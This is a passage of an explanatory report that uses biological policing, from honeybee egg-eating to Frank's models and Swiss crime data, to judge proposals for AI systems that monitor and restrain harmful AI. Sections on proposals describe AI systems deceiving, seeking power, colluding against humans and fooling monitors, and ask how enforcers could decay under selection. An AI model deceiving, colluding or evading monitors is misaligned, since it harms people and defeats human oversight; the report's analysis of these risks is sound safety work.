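# Where the analogy between biological policing and AI enforcers breaks down

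## What is biological policing, and why compare AI enforcers with it?

Biological policing is behaviour or mechanisms that stop members of a group from gaining at the group's expense. Biologists have found it in insect colonies, animal bodies, genomes and partnerships between species. In the 2020s, some writers on AI safety proposed AI systems that would detect and restrain harmful ones, and cited living things or early human societies as reasons to think this could work. Whether biology supports their proposals depends on why policing works where it does.

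### Egg-eating in the honeybee

The standard example of biological policing is the honeybee, *Apis mellifera*. A colony has one mated queen and tens of thousands of workers. Workers cannot mate, but they still have ovaries, and in bees an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so a worker can lay eggs that would grow into her sons. Very few of these eggs survive, because other workers eat them.

Ratnieks and Visscher demonstrated this in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). Ratnieks describes the procedure in *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides. The experimenters took worker-laid eggs from queenless colonies and queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen. They moved both kinds into neighbouring cells of a comb, put the comb in a part of another hive that its queen could not reach, and checked it at intervals. An hour later, many of the worker-laid eggs had gone while queen-laid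 eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated against the workers' eggs. Visscher's *Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (1996) cites the 1989 work for the finding that fewer than 1 worker-laid egg in 100 develops. *Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs* (Kärcher and Ratnieks, 2014) puts the share killed in earlier experiments at about 98%, which is close to Visscher's figure but slightly less severe.

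In those experiments, the bees also killed about half of the queen-laid eggs. If that happened in ordinary hives, policing would waste many of the queen's eggs. Kärcher and Ratnieks suspected the method, since forceps and an unfamiliar hive might make any egg seem wrong to the workers, so they watched queen-laid eggs that nobody had touched. They found that over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers wrongly removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs from the cells where males grow and 4.1% from the cells where workers grow. The queen refilled most of the emptied cells within three days. The error rate is therefore much lower than it first looked, though not zero, and the colony can tolerate it partly because lost eggs are easy to replace.

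Some workers still lay eggs despite policing. Visscher estimated how many they lay before other workers eat them. A fresh egg carries its mother's version of a certain enzyme, so he chose colonies in which the queen's version differed from that of most of her workers. Of 413 male eggs collected at two-hour intervals, 8 could not have been the queen's, compared with 4 of 1,549 eggs left overnight for up to 16 hours. After correcting for eggs already eaten and for workers whose enzyme matched the queen's, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, though his data fit anything from 4% to 14%. At the removal rate he measured, the number of eggs left from a worker-laid batch halves roughly every 27 minutes. Only about 1 in 1,000 adult males is a worker's son. Order in the hive therefore depends on an ongoing conflict in which a very small number of workers, on the order of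 1 in 10,000, keep laying eggs and others keep eating them.

### The terms

A worker that lays eggs in a colony with a queen is a *cheater*, a member that gains by breaking the group's cooperative arrangement. The word doesn't imply intent, so a tumour cell can be a cheater too. The *enforcer* is whatever does the policing, here the worker that eats the egg. The *target* is the individual, cell or AI system that an enforcer acts against. The *protected party* is those whose interests the policing serves. In a hive the enforcers belong to the protected party, whereas for AI enforcers the protected party is people.

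*Relatedness* (r) is how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a gene. It is 0 for strangers and 1 for clones. A worker honeybee has an r of 0.5 with her own son and 0.25 with her brother, a son of the queen. Her r with another worker's son is only about 0.15, because the queen mates with 10 to 20 males and so most workers are half-sisters. Based on these numbers, a worker does best by laying eggs herself and stopping every other worker from doing so. Workers eat each other's eggs, and biologists dispute how much of this is due to relatedness and how much to the harm that worker reproduction does to the colony. In *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, Hammond and Keller (2004) complain that most of the literature had ignored this harm.

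Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, offer a formal definition that covers far more than bees. Suppose an individual invests an amount *a* in enforcement and deals with *n* partners. Let zᵢ be how selfishly partner *i* behaves, and βᵢ how much that partner's selfishness matters to the individual. The selfishness that the individual experiences is then

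y(a) = Σ βᵢ(a) zᵢ(a), summed over all the partners.

The investment enforces cooperation if y falls as *a* rises (dy/da < 0). Under the formula, an enforcer can lower y in two ways. It can shrink the β of the worst partners by avoiding, expelling or killing them, which Ågren and colleagues call partner choice. Or it can shrink z, so that the same partners behave less selfishly, which they call partner manipulation. Workers of the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* use partner manipulation when they hold down a nestmate that is challenging the colony's breeding female.

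Ågren and colleagues count an action as enforcement only if it evolved at least partly because it reduces selfishness. Read strictly, this condition excludes anything an engineer builds. The definition of policing at the start of this section omits the condition, and so covers AI systems as well as bees. As a result, calling an action "policing" in this report does not imply anything about why the enforcer does it.

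### Enforcement from genes to partnerships between species

The 2019 review began as a narrower survey of cooperation among unrelated partners, Ågren recalls in a blog post with the review's title. He and Foster expected shared interests to explain most of this cooperation. Genes in one genome, for example, depend on the same organism, so none should benefit from harming it. But the more Ågren and Foster read, the less adequate this explanation seemed.

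The human genome was a large part of the reason for comparing AI enforcers with biological policing. About half of it consists of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome, often doing the organism some harm. Genomes limit them by silencing them, often with small RNA molecules. After one of them, the P element, turned up in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 1970s, American fly populations took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence it.

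Conflict also arises between a cell and what lives inside it. Many insects carry the bacterium *Wolbachia* in their cells and pass it on through their eggs. *Wolbachia* gains nothing from male hosts, and in some species it kills them as embryos. In the Great Eggfly butterfly, this can reduce males to a few percent of the population. A gene in the butterfly's own nucleus that lets males survive can reverse this, and it can spread in only a few generations.

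In animal bodies, the cheaters are cells that divide without restraint. Many damaged cells destroy themselves before they become cancerous, and the immune system can attack tumours that form anyway. Elephants have multiple copies of the tumour-suppressing gene TP53, while humans have one, and elephant cells self-destruct much more readily after DNA damage. This may be why elephants die of cancer less often than people do, despite their size. In Tasmanian devils, by contrast, a facial tumour spreads from one animal to another, apparently because their immune genes vary too little for their bodies to reject foreign tissue.

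Insect colonies have methods of policing besides egg-eating. Honeybee workers control which larvae become queens by raising only those few in special cells. In some stingless bees, workers lack this control and each larva determines whether it becomes a queen. Around a fifth of the females then emerge as queens, and the workers kill them immediately.

Among vertebrates, breeding male superb fairy-wrens punish helpers that experimenters have temporarily kept from helping. Humans punish too, but they also choose their partners and track reputations, mostly among unrelated people.

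Biological policing involves the least related partners when it occurs between species. Some fig trees abort fruits that contain the larvae of wasps whose mothers brought no pollen. The bobtail squid houses luminous bacteria and uses their light to hunt and hide. Several mechanisms in the squid keep out or suppress bacteria that do not glow. These appear to remove nearly all selfish behaviour from the partnership, even though squid and bacteria are unrelated and each generation of squid has to pick up its bacteria afresh.

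Ågren and colleagues concede that the examples in their survey come from systems where researchers had gone looking for enforcement. To get round this, they built mathematical models of six systems, from replicating molecules in a primitive cell to plants and their pollinators. In each model they first let selfishness evolve unopposed, which always damaged cooperation, and then let enforcement evolve too. Enforcement spread in all six under a wide range of conditions, though it did worse where it reduced the enforcer's own fitness. These results show that enforcement can evolve easily, but not that it usually has. Comparisons across related species are more persuasive. Among nine wasp species and the honeybee, there is more cooperation where workers' eggs are removed more reliably, and among figs there is more where the trees abort unpollinated fruit more readily.

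Two more findings from the review matter for any attempt to copy this arrangement. Enforcement is less of a burden when the enforcer has the advantage, either through individual power, as a host has over its microbes, or through numbers, as the workers have in a hive. Enforcement can also fail badly, as when some lineages of honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, which can cause whole colonies to collapse. Escaping detection or sanction in this way is called *evasion*.

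### Proposals for AI enforcers

An *AI enforcer* is an AI system tasked with detecting and restraining harmful AI systems on behalf of people. It might block an action, cut off access to a network, or shut a system down. The appeal is mostly practical, because if AI systems come to act in large numbers and faster than people can follow, people will not be able to monitor them, but another AI system might be able to.

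The fullest early proposal comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI systems that deceive and seek power. One remedy he proposes is an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Many AI systems with differing goals, helped by humans, would band together against any system that tried to exploit the rest or seize control. Each would give up some of its power in return for protection and order. Hendrycks reasons that rules matter little when nobody enforces them, and he thinks such a coalition is the best defence against an AI system that is already malicious. He wants the technical groundwork laid early, citing the internet, which has needed decades of patches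 because its designers gave little thought to security.

Hendrycks models the coalition on human groups. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm used the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" for a group whose weaker members combine to hold down the strongest. Hendrycks contrasts this with capuchin monkeys, whose top males eat first and mate with whomever they choose. Weapons helped humans escape that pattern, since a weak person with a pistol can beat a strong person without one.

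Hendrycks acknowledges that the coalition works only as long as no single system is stronger than all the others combined, and that power is often distributed very unevenly. A robust AI system may also have few weaknesses for the others to exploit. If the members colluded against humans, having made it easier for them to cooperate would be catastrophic. To guard against collusion, he wants the coalition to depend on people, but he concedes that "there isn't much that humans can offer to advanced AIs". As evidence that lopsided partnerships exist in nature, he mentions reef corals, which shelter algae and receive as much as 90% of the organic material that the algae make. He also suggests building AI systems so that they need human wellbeing in order to function. He recommends this as a short-term measure, because he expects evolutionary pressure to undo that dependence eventually.

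A 2026 essay on AI societies takes the immune system as its model. The writer accepts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that nobody can fully predict, monitor or control sufficiently advanced AI, and asks whether a society of many interacting AI systems could survive without an immune system, even a poor one. The body's defences detect something out of place, contain it and learn from the encounter, without foreseeing the next virus. They let people live outside sterile chambers, even though cancers and new infections sometimes get through. By analogy, large numbers of AI systems would watch one another's behaviour, flag anomalies, and jointly slow, isolate or shut down an offender. No monitor would need to be cleverer than the systems it watched. Deceiving many monitors at once should be much harder than deceiving one, to the extent that they detect things independently.

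This is a reasonable case for having some defence rather than none, but it does much less to establish whom the defence would serve. A body's immune system protects that body, and the writer acknowledges that an AI society has no equally clear beneficiary. The writer also gives up on standards that humans impose from outside, in favour of standards that grow out of the AI systems' own interest in a stable society, which changes who is protected. An immune system of that kind might keep order among AI systems very well and do nothing for people, so it would count as an AI enforcer only if something else tied it to human interests. Hendrycks's coalition has the same gap, though he tries to close it by making the members depend on people.

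### When a biological lesson carries over

A lesson from biological policing carries over to AI enforcers only if the cause that makes it true in biology is also present among them, or has a working substitute. Resemblance is weak evidence that a lesson carries over. A monitoring program that deletes a harmful agent looks something like a worker insect eating an egg, but the likeness gives no reason to expect that the program will keep deleting harmful agents or will pick the right targets.

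Honeybee workers police one another with nobody in charge. Whether or not relatedness explains this, the cause is what a worker's genes stand to gain or lose, through her brothers and nephews or through the health of the colony that rears them. AI systems have no brothers or nephews, so the lesson does not transfer to them directly, but it might if another incentive took the place of kinship. The squid, for example, is not related to its bacteria but polices them because it needs the light they produce.

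Other lessons look easier to apply to AI. Ratnieks points out that a queen can police a small nest by herself but could not police a honeybee colony of up to 50,000 workers. The workers can, because the number of potential enforcers grows with the number of potential cheaters. That explanation does not depend on genes. People can run many copies of a monitoring system, so AI enforcement seems able to scale in the same way, provided that the copies do not all miss the same things.

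Failing the test does not show that AI enforcers will fail. It removes biology as a reason for expecting them to succeed, and the case then has to rest on evidence about AI systems themselves. Four differences between living enforcers and AI enforcers put the biological causes in doubt:

- People design AI enforcers, whereas living ones evolved. After that, people may choose which systems to copy (breeding), or competition may settle it with nobody in charge (open selection).
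- AI enforcers share no kinship or reproduction with the people they are meant to protect.
- Developers can alter an AI enforcer quickly, and it may be able to alter itself or its successors, which is *self-modification*.
- There may be a large *capability gap*, meaning a large difference in ability, between an AI enforcer and its target or between the enforcer and the people it protects.

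## Why do biological enforcers keep enforcing?

A worker honeybee that eats another worker's egg could have spent that time feeding larvae or fetching nectar. If she left the policing to her nestmates, she would live in the same orderly hive with less effort. Natural selection should therefore remove policing unless it helps the workers that do it, or their relatives, leave more descendants. Biologists explain this gain mainly in two ways, by relatedness and by colony efficiency. Whether anything similar could keep an AI enforcer at work depends partly on which explanation is right.

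### Brothers and nephews

The relatedness account concerns two kinds of male that a worker might help to raise: her brothers, who are the queen's sons, and her nephews, who are other workers' sons. Her relatedness to a brother is 0.25 however many males the queen has mated with. Her relatedness to a nephew is half her relatedness to his mother, or r/2, where r is the average relatedness among the colony's workers. The difference between nephew and brother is therefore

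r/2 − 1/4 = (2r − 1)/4

The value of r depends on how many fathers the workers have. If M males contribute equally, r = 1/4 + 1/(2M), which gives these results:

| Fathers (M) | r among workers | Relatedness to a brother | Relatedness to a nephew | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Workers are predicted to leave one another's eggs alone when they are more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so most of the colony's males should be workers' sons. If they are more closely related to the queen's sons, they are predicted to police, and the males should be the queen's. The number of fathers affects only how a worker should treat other workers' eggs, because her own sons are always her closest male kin.

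When fathers contribute unequally, M is lower than the number of matings. *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction* (Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues, 2011) describes a Saxon wasp queen that had mated with two males, whose unequal contributions lowered M to 1.60. That makes r 0.56 and the difference +0.03, so her workers should tolerate one another's eggs, though the margin is small.

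According to *Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016), Starr first suggested in 1984 that workers should interfere with each other's egg-laying once the queen has the equivalent of more than two mates. Genetic calculations published in 1987 and 1988 gave the same threshold.

The threshold assumes that eating a nephew makes room for a brother. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) includes a term for this, α, which is the number of the queen's sons that each worker's son displaces. Relatedness favors policing only if 0.25α is greater than the worker's relatedness to a nephew, which with ten fathers means that α must exceed 0.6. If the colony has room to spare and each nephew displaces only half a brother on average, relatedness alone does not favor egg-eating, even with ten fathers.

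### The harm done by laying workers

According to the efficiency account, workers police because egg-laying by workers harms the colony. A worker that lays eggs usually does less other work. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä et al., 2004) collects measurements of the damage. In queenless colonies of the ant *Leptothorax allardycei*, struggles for dominance cut the time that workers spend on brood care by 15%. In three wasp species, queenless colonies with laying workers produced 50%, 74% and 75% as much as colonies of the same size with a queen. In one of these species, the prairie yellowjacket, observers never saw laying workers forage. When active, these workers mostly laid eggs or harassed others.

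These figures show that laying workers can do a lot of harm, but they probably overstate the harm a few would do in an ordinary colony, because a colony that loses its queen changes in many other ways and has many more laying workers. Hammond and Keller describe two further harms in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*. The colony may end up with more male larvae than it can feed, and a worker may mistakenly replace one of the queen's female eggs with a male egg of her own. A worker that prevents these harms benefits along with the rest of the colony, however many fathers the workers have.

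Foster and Ratnieks (2001) propose that workers may also gain from eating male eggs by shifting the colony's sex ratio toward females. Workers that share a single father are much more closely related to their sisters than to their brothers, so they do better if the colony raises more young queens and fewer males.

Policing in some species is hard to explain by relatedness alone. The queen of the European hornet, *Vespa crabro*, mates once, so her workers should prefer nephews to brothers, yet they police one another and all the males are the queen's sons. Workers of the ant *Platythyrea punctata* also police one another, but they can produce daughters without mating, so a choice between brothers and nephews cannot be the reason.

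Both accounts could be true at once, but they predict different patterns across species. The relatedness account predicts that workers' sons should be common where r is high and rare where it is low, while the efficiency account predicts no such link.

### Two surveys of ants, bees and wasps

Hammond and Keller looked for the link in 50 species: 16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps. They included only studies that used genetic markers to identify males' parents, in colonies with a queen and workers with functional ovaries. For each species, they compared the share of males that were workers' sons with the relatedness difference, (2r − 1)/4, correcting for similarities between species due to shared ancestry.

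The relatedness account predicts that workers' sons make up a larger share of males the more closely workers are related to nephews than to brothers. Hammond and Keller found no significant link, and the fitted slope was slightly negative (−2.14, p = 0.13). In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to nephews than to brothers, but in 30 of those, fewer than a tenth of the males were workers' sons. Hammond and Keller concluded that the harm that worker reproduction does to the colony probably explains most of the variation between species. They also suspected that the early examples of policing had come mostly from species whose queens mate with many males because the relatedness account had led researchers to look there.

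Two years later, Wenseleers and Ratnieks published a larger survey with the opposite result. A news report, *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006), described it as rescuing the textbook theory. Ratnieks gives the figures in his lecture slides. The analysis of male parentage covered 90 species. In the 75 where workers were more closely related to nephews than to brothers, workers' sons made up 14% of males on average, compared with 0.14% in the 15 where the reverse was true. The survey also included direct observations of behaviour. Workers policed in all 7 species where relatedness favoured it, but in only 7 of 34 where it did not. The links remained highly significant after correction for shared descent.

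Much of the disagreement probably comes from which species each study sampled. At most seven of Hammond and Keller's species had a negative relatedness difference, and these were clustered in groups of closely related species such as the honeybees. When they tested only whether the difference was positive or negative, they had just three independent comparisons. Their main analysis had a better than 75% chance of detecting a large effect but could easily have missed a smaller one. Wenseleers and Ratnieks had at least twice as many species for which the theory predicts policing.

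In all the surveys, workers' sons are uncommon even where relatedness favours them, which is awkward for the relatedness account. They average 14% of males there, which is a hundred times 0.14% but far short of a majority. Part of the reason is that queens police too. A queen's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to her daughters' sons, so she gains from eating workers' eggs whenever this does her little harm. In Ratnieks's figures, queens police in about nine-tenths of the species where workers have no relatedness reason to police, and in none of the four species where workers have such a reason and data exist on queens. The relatedness account therefore predicts workers' behaviour well when there are many fathers, but it is much less accurate about how many sons workers raise when there is only one father.

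Later critics doubted that comparing species could settle the matter. Olejarz and colleagues point out that species differ in many ways besides how often their queens mate. Researchers had found policing in every multiple-mating species they had studied and in about 20% of the single-mating ones. Olejarz and colleagues object that biologists counted the absence of policing under single mating as support for the relatedness account, but attributed its presence there to efficiency. Genetic studies are also ambiguous, because if nearly all the males are the queen's sons, workers may be eating each other's eggs or may not be laying any.

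A test within one species avoids some of these problems. In the Saxon wasp, *Dolichovespula saxonica*, some queens mate once and others several times. Foster and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that workers of this species policed only in nests with several fathers, but they studied only nine nests. Bonckaert and colleagues repeated the study on 23 Danish nests, 11 of which still had a queen, and found no correlation between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. In one nest whose queen had mated with three males, 98.7% of the males from the small cells were workers' sons, while a nest with a once-mated queen had none, the reverse of the prediction. The nest's stage in the season and the kind of cell in which males grew explained the pattern better. Chemicals on the workers' bodies also seemed to carry too little information for a worker to tell how many fathers her colony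 had.

Eleven nests is a small sample, and Bonckaert and colleagues allow that wasps elsewhere may behave differently. Their result also doesn't contradict the larger survey. A worker that can't tell how many fathers her nest has can't adjust her behaviour to that number, but over many generations selection could still adapt a species' behaviour to its usual number of fathers.

### How small a change in efficiency matters

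Olejarz and colleagues modelled the spread of a gene that makes workers police, to try to settle how relatedness and efficiency combine. They tracked the gene through queens, workers and males, and let the colony's output of young queens and males vary with the share of workers that police. If policing leaves output exactly unchanged, the model reproduces the traditional result that the gene fails to spread when queens mate once, is neutral when they mate twice, and spreads when they mate three times.

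Very small changes in colony output can outweigh the effect of relatedness on whether policing spreads. Suppose queens mate once, and 99% of males are the queen's sons if half the workers police and 100% if all do. Relatedness then works against policing, but a gene for policing still spreads if output rises by 0.1% when half the workers police and by 0.31% when all do. With three matings, relatedness favours policing. But if 98% of males are the queen's sons when a third of workers police and 99% when half do, the gene fails if output falls by 0.1% when a third police and by 0.21% when half do. With two matings, the gene spreads if policing raises output at all and fails if it lowers it.

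Such changes in output are plausible. Policing takes energy, and enforcers sometimes eat the queen's eggs by mistake. But workers that do not lay have more time for other work, and some researchers think that workers' eggs are less likely to survive anyway, though others dispute this. These effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

However, the figures are so small partly because the model assumes that policing by half the workers already removes nearly all the workers' sons. Suppose instead that 75% of males are the queen's when half the workers police and 90% when all do. Under the model's formula for single mating, if output rises by 1% with half the workers policing, it must rise by about 6% with all of them policing before the gene can spread. That is still modest compared with the losses that Wenseleers and colleagues collected, but it is not negligible. The model shows that relatedness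 can't be considered on its own, but not how often efficiency outweighs it in real colonies. Biologists have few reliable measurements of how policing affects a colony's output.

### Frank's model: why low relatedness can favour policing

Policing also needs an explanation in groups other than bee colonies. *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995) begins with the origin of cells. Early molecules that copied themselves had to cooperate in groups, and parasites among them could have taken the benefits of the group without contributing. One remedy is to prevent members from gaining at each other's expense. The cell division that produces eggs and sperm does this by giving both copies of each chromosome an equal chance of reaching the next generation, so a chromosome can do better only if the whole organism does.

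Frank's model asks when individuals will pay to bring about this state of affairs. Each member of a group has a level of competitiveness, z, which is how hard it tries to take a larger share of the group's resources. It also has a level of policing, a, which costs it a fraction c of its fitness for each unit. In Frank's 2003 restatement, leaving out any direct cost of competing, an individual's fitness is

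w = (1 − ca) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

where ā and z̄ are the group's averages. The first factor is what remains after the individual has paid for its policing. The second is its share of the resources: policing divides a fraction ā of them equally, and members compete for the rest. The third is the success of the whole group, which competition reduces unless policing suppresses it.

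Without policing, the formula reduces to (z/z̄)(1 − z̄). An individual that competes harder takes a larger share of a smaller total. Relatedness limits competition because a fierce competitor's relatives tend to compete fiercely too, which shrinks the total they share. Competition settles at z = 1 − r, and average fitness falls to r. Wenseleers and colleagues obtain the same value for the share of workers that should lay eggs in a large queenless colony whose output falls in proportion to the number laying. That share would be 70% with ten fathers and 25% with one.

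Now let a few individuals police slightly. Each unit of policing lifts the group's success by rz, as seen from the enforcer's side, because it suppresses competition z and the enforcer's groupmates tend to police to the extent that they share its genes. It costs the enforcer c(1 − z), a fraction c of the fitness that competition has left it. Policing therefore spreads when

rz > c(1 − z)

Putting in z = 1 − r turns this into r(1 − r) > cr, or simply r < 1 − c.

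If r = 0.25 and c = 0.1, competition settles at 0.75. The gain from policing is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and the loss is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the gain is 7.5 times the loss. If r is 0.95 instead, competition settles at only 0.05. The gain is 0.0475 and the loss is 0.095, so policing produces a net loss.

This result surprised Frank, since people usually expect relatives to do more for the group. Greater relatedness does help policing if the level of competition stays the same, because rz grows with r. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, confirmed this by working through the genetics of full and half siblings. But competition falls as relatedness rises, because close relatives restrain themselves, and this leaves an enforcer little to prevent. In groups with low relatedness, competition destroys most of what the members could have had, so an enforcer has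 much to recover and little to lose.

The last part of that explanation depends on the model's assumption that policing takes a fraction of the enforcer's fitness. An enforcer in a ruined group therefore loses little, because its fitness is already low. If policing instead took a fixed amount of fitness c in every group, it would spread only if r(1 − r) > c. With c = 0.1, r would have to lie between about 0.11 and 0.89. Below that range, the group badly needs policing, but too little of the benefit returns to the enforcer. Whether the lowest relatedness favours policing therefore depends on how the fitness lost to policing varies with the group's fitness, and this will differ between a bee eating an egg and an animal breaking up a fight.

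Brandvain and Wade also find that groups need not reach the outcome that Frank calculated. Enforcers can coexist stably with members that never police, as can strong competitors with weak ones. New mutations could still move a population towards Frank's outcome, but so slowly that few species would last long enough to reach it.

Frank (1996) extended the model to individuals of differing vigour and found that small differences in vigour produce large differences in how much they police. Strong or well-fed individuals lose relatively less by policing, so they do most of it. This is one reason why policing often falls to a dominant animal, even if that animal is no more public-spirited than the rest.

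### A test on Swiss cantons

Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, examined whether people follow the same pattern by comparing Switzerland's 26 cantons, which run their own police forces under a common criminal code. He measured cheating by registered crimes per head and policing by police spending per head. He had no data on relatedness, so he built an index of similarity from each canton's population size and share of foreigners, reasoning that people may still respond to signs that once indicated kinship.

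The theory makes three predictions, and the first two held in 2005, 2007 and 2009. Cantons with more similar residents had less crime after controlling for police spending (correlations from −0.56 to −0.81), and they spent less on police (−0.53 to −0.59). In the data for 2008 and 2009, Appenzell Innerrhoden, with under 16,000 people, had about 27 crimes per 1,000 people and spent about 240 francs a head on police. Geneva had about 141 crimes per 1,000 people and spent nearly 800 francs a head.

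The third prediction, that more policing means less crime, seemed to fail because cantons that spent more on police had more crime in all three years. Kümmerli attributes this to cantons with more crime hiring more police, so he looked at changes between 2005 and 2007. In the 16 cantons that raised spending, crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 people, and in the 6 that cut it, crime rose by 1.8 per 1,000. The correlation between changes in spending and changes in crime was −0.44 (p = 0.04).

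The change over time is reasonable evidence that policing reduces crime, though it covers one interval and few cantons. The test is much weaker evidence about relatedness, because large cities differ from mountain valleys in many ways that affect crime, and the index can't separate these from similarity. The second prediction also has a causation problem. If less similar cantons have more crime for any reason, and spending follows crime, the expected correlation will appear even if kinship plays no part. Kümmerli suggests another explanation, that people in small, settled communities behave well because they will meet again and have reputations to protect. Police officers also receive a salary, a return that the biological models leave out.

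### Kinship as one route to a gain

In Frank's model, r is an individual's average relatedness to its whole group, including itself, so it measures more than family ties. An individual's relatedness to itself is 1, so in a group of four strangers r is a quarter of 1 plus three quarters of 0, or 0.25. This is the same value as in the worked example, and policing benefits the enforcer just as much, because even without kin in the group it receives a share of whatever its policing saves.

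That share shrinks as the group grows. Among 1,000 strangers r is only 0.001, so policing must take very little effort or bring the enforcer some other return. In large groups, kinship makes up the shortfall. A honeybee worker is one of tens of thousands, but if the workers have ten fathers between them, her average relatedness to the others is still 0.3. Of this, 0.25 comes from the mother they all share and 0.05 from the tenth of them who also share her father. Kinship therefore makes the hive's losses partly the worker's own, as membership alone does in a small group.

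In bees and wasps, policing benefits the enforcer or its relatives. Where a colony has many fathers, a worker gains because the colony raises her brothers instead of her nephews. In the hornet, whose colonies have a single father, she probably gains because the colony works better. A queen gains by protecting her own sons. Biologists disagree about how much each of these benefits contributes. According to Frank, costly policing of this kind spreads only when the benefits of a more successful group return to the individuals that police and to their kin.

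He applies the condition to partnerships between species too. A host that stops its microbes from competing with each other may get better service from them, as the squid does from its glowing bacteria, and selection then maintains the policing even though host and microbes are unrelated. If the host gets no direct benefit, its policing may not spread unless something else supports it, for example if related hosts share the microbes over time and compete with other groups of hosts.

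An enforcer's *stake* is how much its own survival or copying depends on how the protected party fares. An enforcer can have a stake because it is related to the protected party, lives in the group, or needs what a partner produces. Biology gives good reason to expect enforcement to last when the enforcer has some kind of stake, and no reason to expect it otherwise.

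## What could bind an enforcer to people who are not its kin?

An AI enforcer shares no genes with the people it protects and does not reproduce with them. In Frank's policing model, that amounts to setting relatedness to zero. Policing spreads in the model when rz > c(1 − z), where z is the level of competition and c is the cost of policing. With r = 0, the benefit disappears and only the cost is left:

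0 > c(1 − z)

This is never true. At best, both sides are zero when z = 1, because competition has destroyed everything and the enforcer has nothing to lose.

An enforcer with zero relatedness (r = 0) recovers none of what its policing saves. This is a stricter condition than being a stranger, since a stranger who belongs to the group still recovers a share. AI enforcers recover nothing by default, because when one stops a fraud, the money stays with the intended victim.

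The model also gives a rough estimate of how fast policing would disappear. Suppose that policing reduces an enforcer's fitness by a tenth, and that 99 enforcers in 100 police fully while the other does none. Both kinds deal with the same people and harmful systems, so they differ only in this loss of fitness, and in each round of copying the active kind leaves nine-tenths as many copies per enforcer as the idle kind. After 44 rounds about half of the enforcers are idle, and after 87 rounds about 99 in 100 are. Hendrycks thinks that many generations of AI systems could one day pass within minutes.

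### When selection applies to AI enforcers

None of this matters for an enforcer that is not under selection. An AI enforcer acts as its training has shaped it to act, whether or not it benefits, just as a smoke alarm sounds without gaining anything by it. Selection requires enforcers that differ in how hard they police, copies that resemble their originals, and some link between an enforcer's policing and the number of its copies. If a single agency runs identical copies of one enforcer and replaces them only from a protected master copy, selection cannot act because the enforcers do not differ.

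A market for enforcers could meet all these conditions. The cost c would be computing bills, delays, and the profitable transactions the enforcer blocks. A company that bears these costs while the public gets most of the protection has a reason to switch to a laxer enforcer, and suppliers will make more copies of whatever sells. Enforcement could therefore weaken even if nobody involved wanted it to.

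Hendrycks expects competition to put AI systems in general under this kind of selection. Whether that forecast holds depends partly on how much control people keep over which systems get copied. If it does hold, something has to replace the missing benefit.

### Hendrycks on kin selection and reciprocity

Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that produce cooperation among living things would not make AI systems help people. He begins with reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, one individual helps another and expects a favour in return, so the two must meet repeatedly. In indirect reciprocity, the helper earns a good reputation, and others then help it. Both require a partner with something to offer. People might have enough to offer AI systems of roughly human ability, but Hendrycks thinks far more capable systems would gain little by cooperating with people. He compares this to how rarely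 people cooperate with ravens, which can do little for them. AI systems could still reciprocate with one another, which would leave people out.

Kin selection favours help between relatives, because a relative is likely to carry the same genes as the helper. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008) gives the condition, known as Hamilton's rule, as rB > C, where r is relatedness, B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper. If r is 0.5, kin selection favours helping when the benefit is more than twice the cost, but if r is 0, no benefit is large enough. Hendrycks states the rule backwards, with the ratio of cost to benefit greater than relatedness, but his conclusion is correct. He adds that AI systems would have much more kinship with each other than with people, so kin selection could turn them against people.

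Shared culture may be a loophole in this argument. Ratnieks and Wenseleers define relatedness as a correlation in genes or behaviour, and note that a shared culture can also produce such a correlation. AI systems that learn from human writing resemble people in this sense. However, this resemblance would favour protection only if protecting people helped to spread the disposition that people and enforcers share. Ratnieks and Wenseleers doubt that cultural relatedness explains much even among humans. In experiments, people often reject an unfair offer from an anonymous partner, although refusing leaves them with nothing. Ratnieks and Wenseleers think this is more likely because one-off dealings with strangers used to be uncommon, and so have not shaped how people respond.

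Hendrycks also discusses group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. This would favour mixed groups of people and AI systems only if the people added something. Otherwise, groups of only AI systems would do better. He also doesn't want to rely on intelligent systems becoming moral through reasoning. That would protect people only if moral truths existed, AI systems could discover them and acted on them, and the results were good for people. A system that became convinced of utilitarianism, for example, might conclude that humans use too much space and energy.

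The argument about kinship is stronger than the argument about reciprocity. What people can offer depends on what they control as well as on how capable they are. A very capable system might still need electricity, hardware or legal permission from people, which would give it a reason to cooperate for as long as they controlled those things. An enforcer can also benefit directly from enforcing, as many living enforcers do, and this requires neither kinship nor a returned favour.

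### Soybeans that penalise bacteria

Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules. The rhizobia fix nitrogen, meaning they convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Several strains often share one plant. A strain that fixed little nitrogen could put more resources into reproducing while the others kept the plant healthy, so such cheaters should spread unless something stops them.

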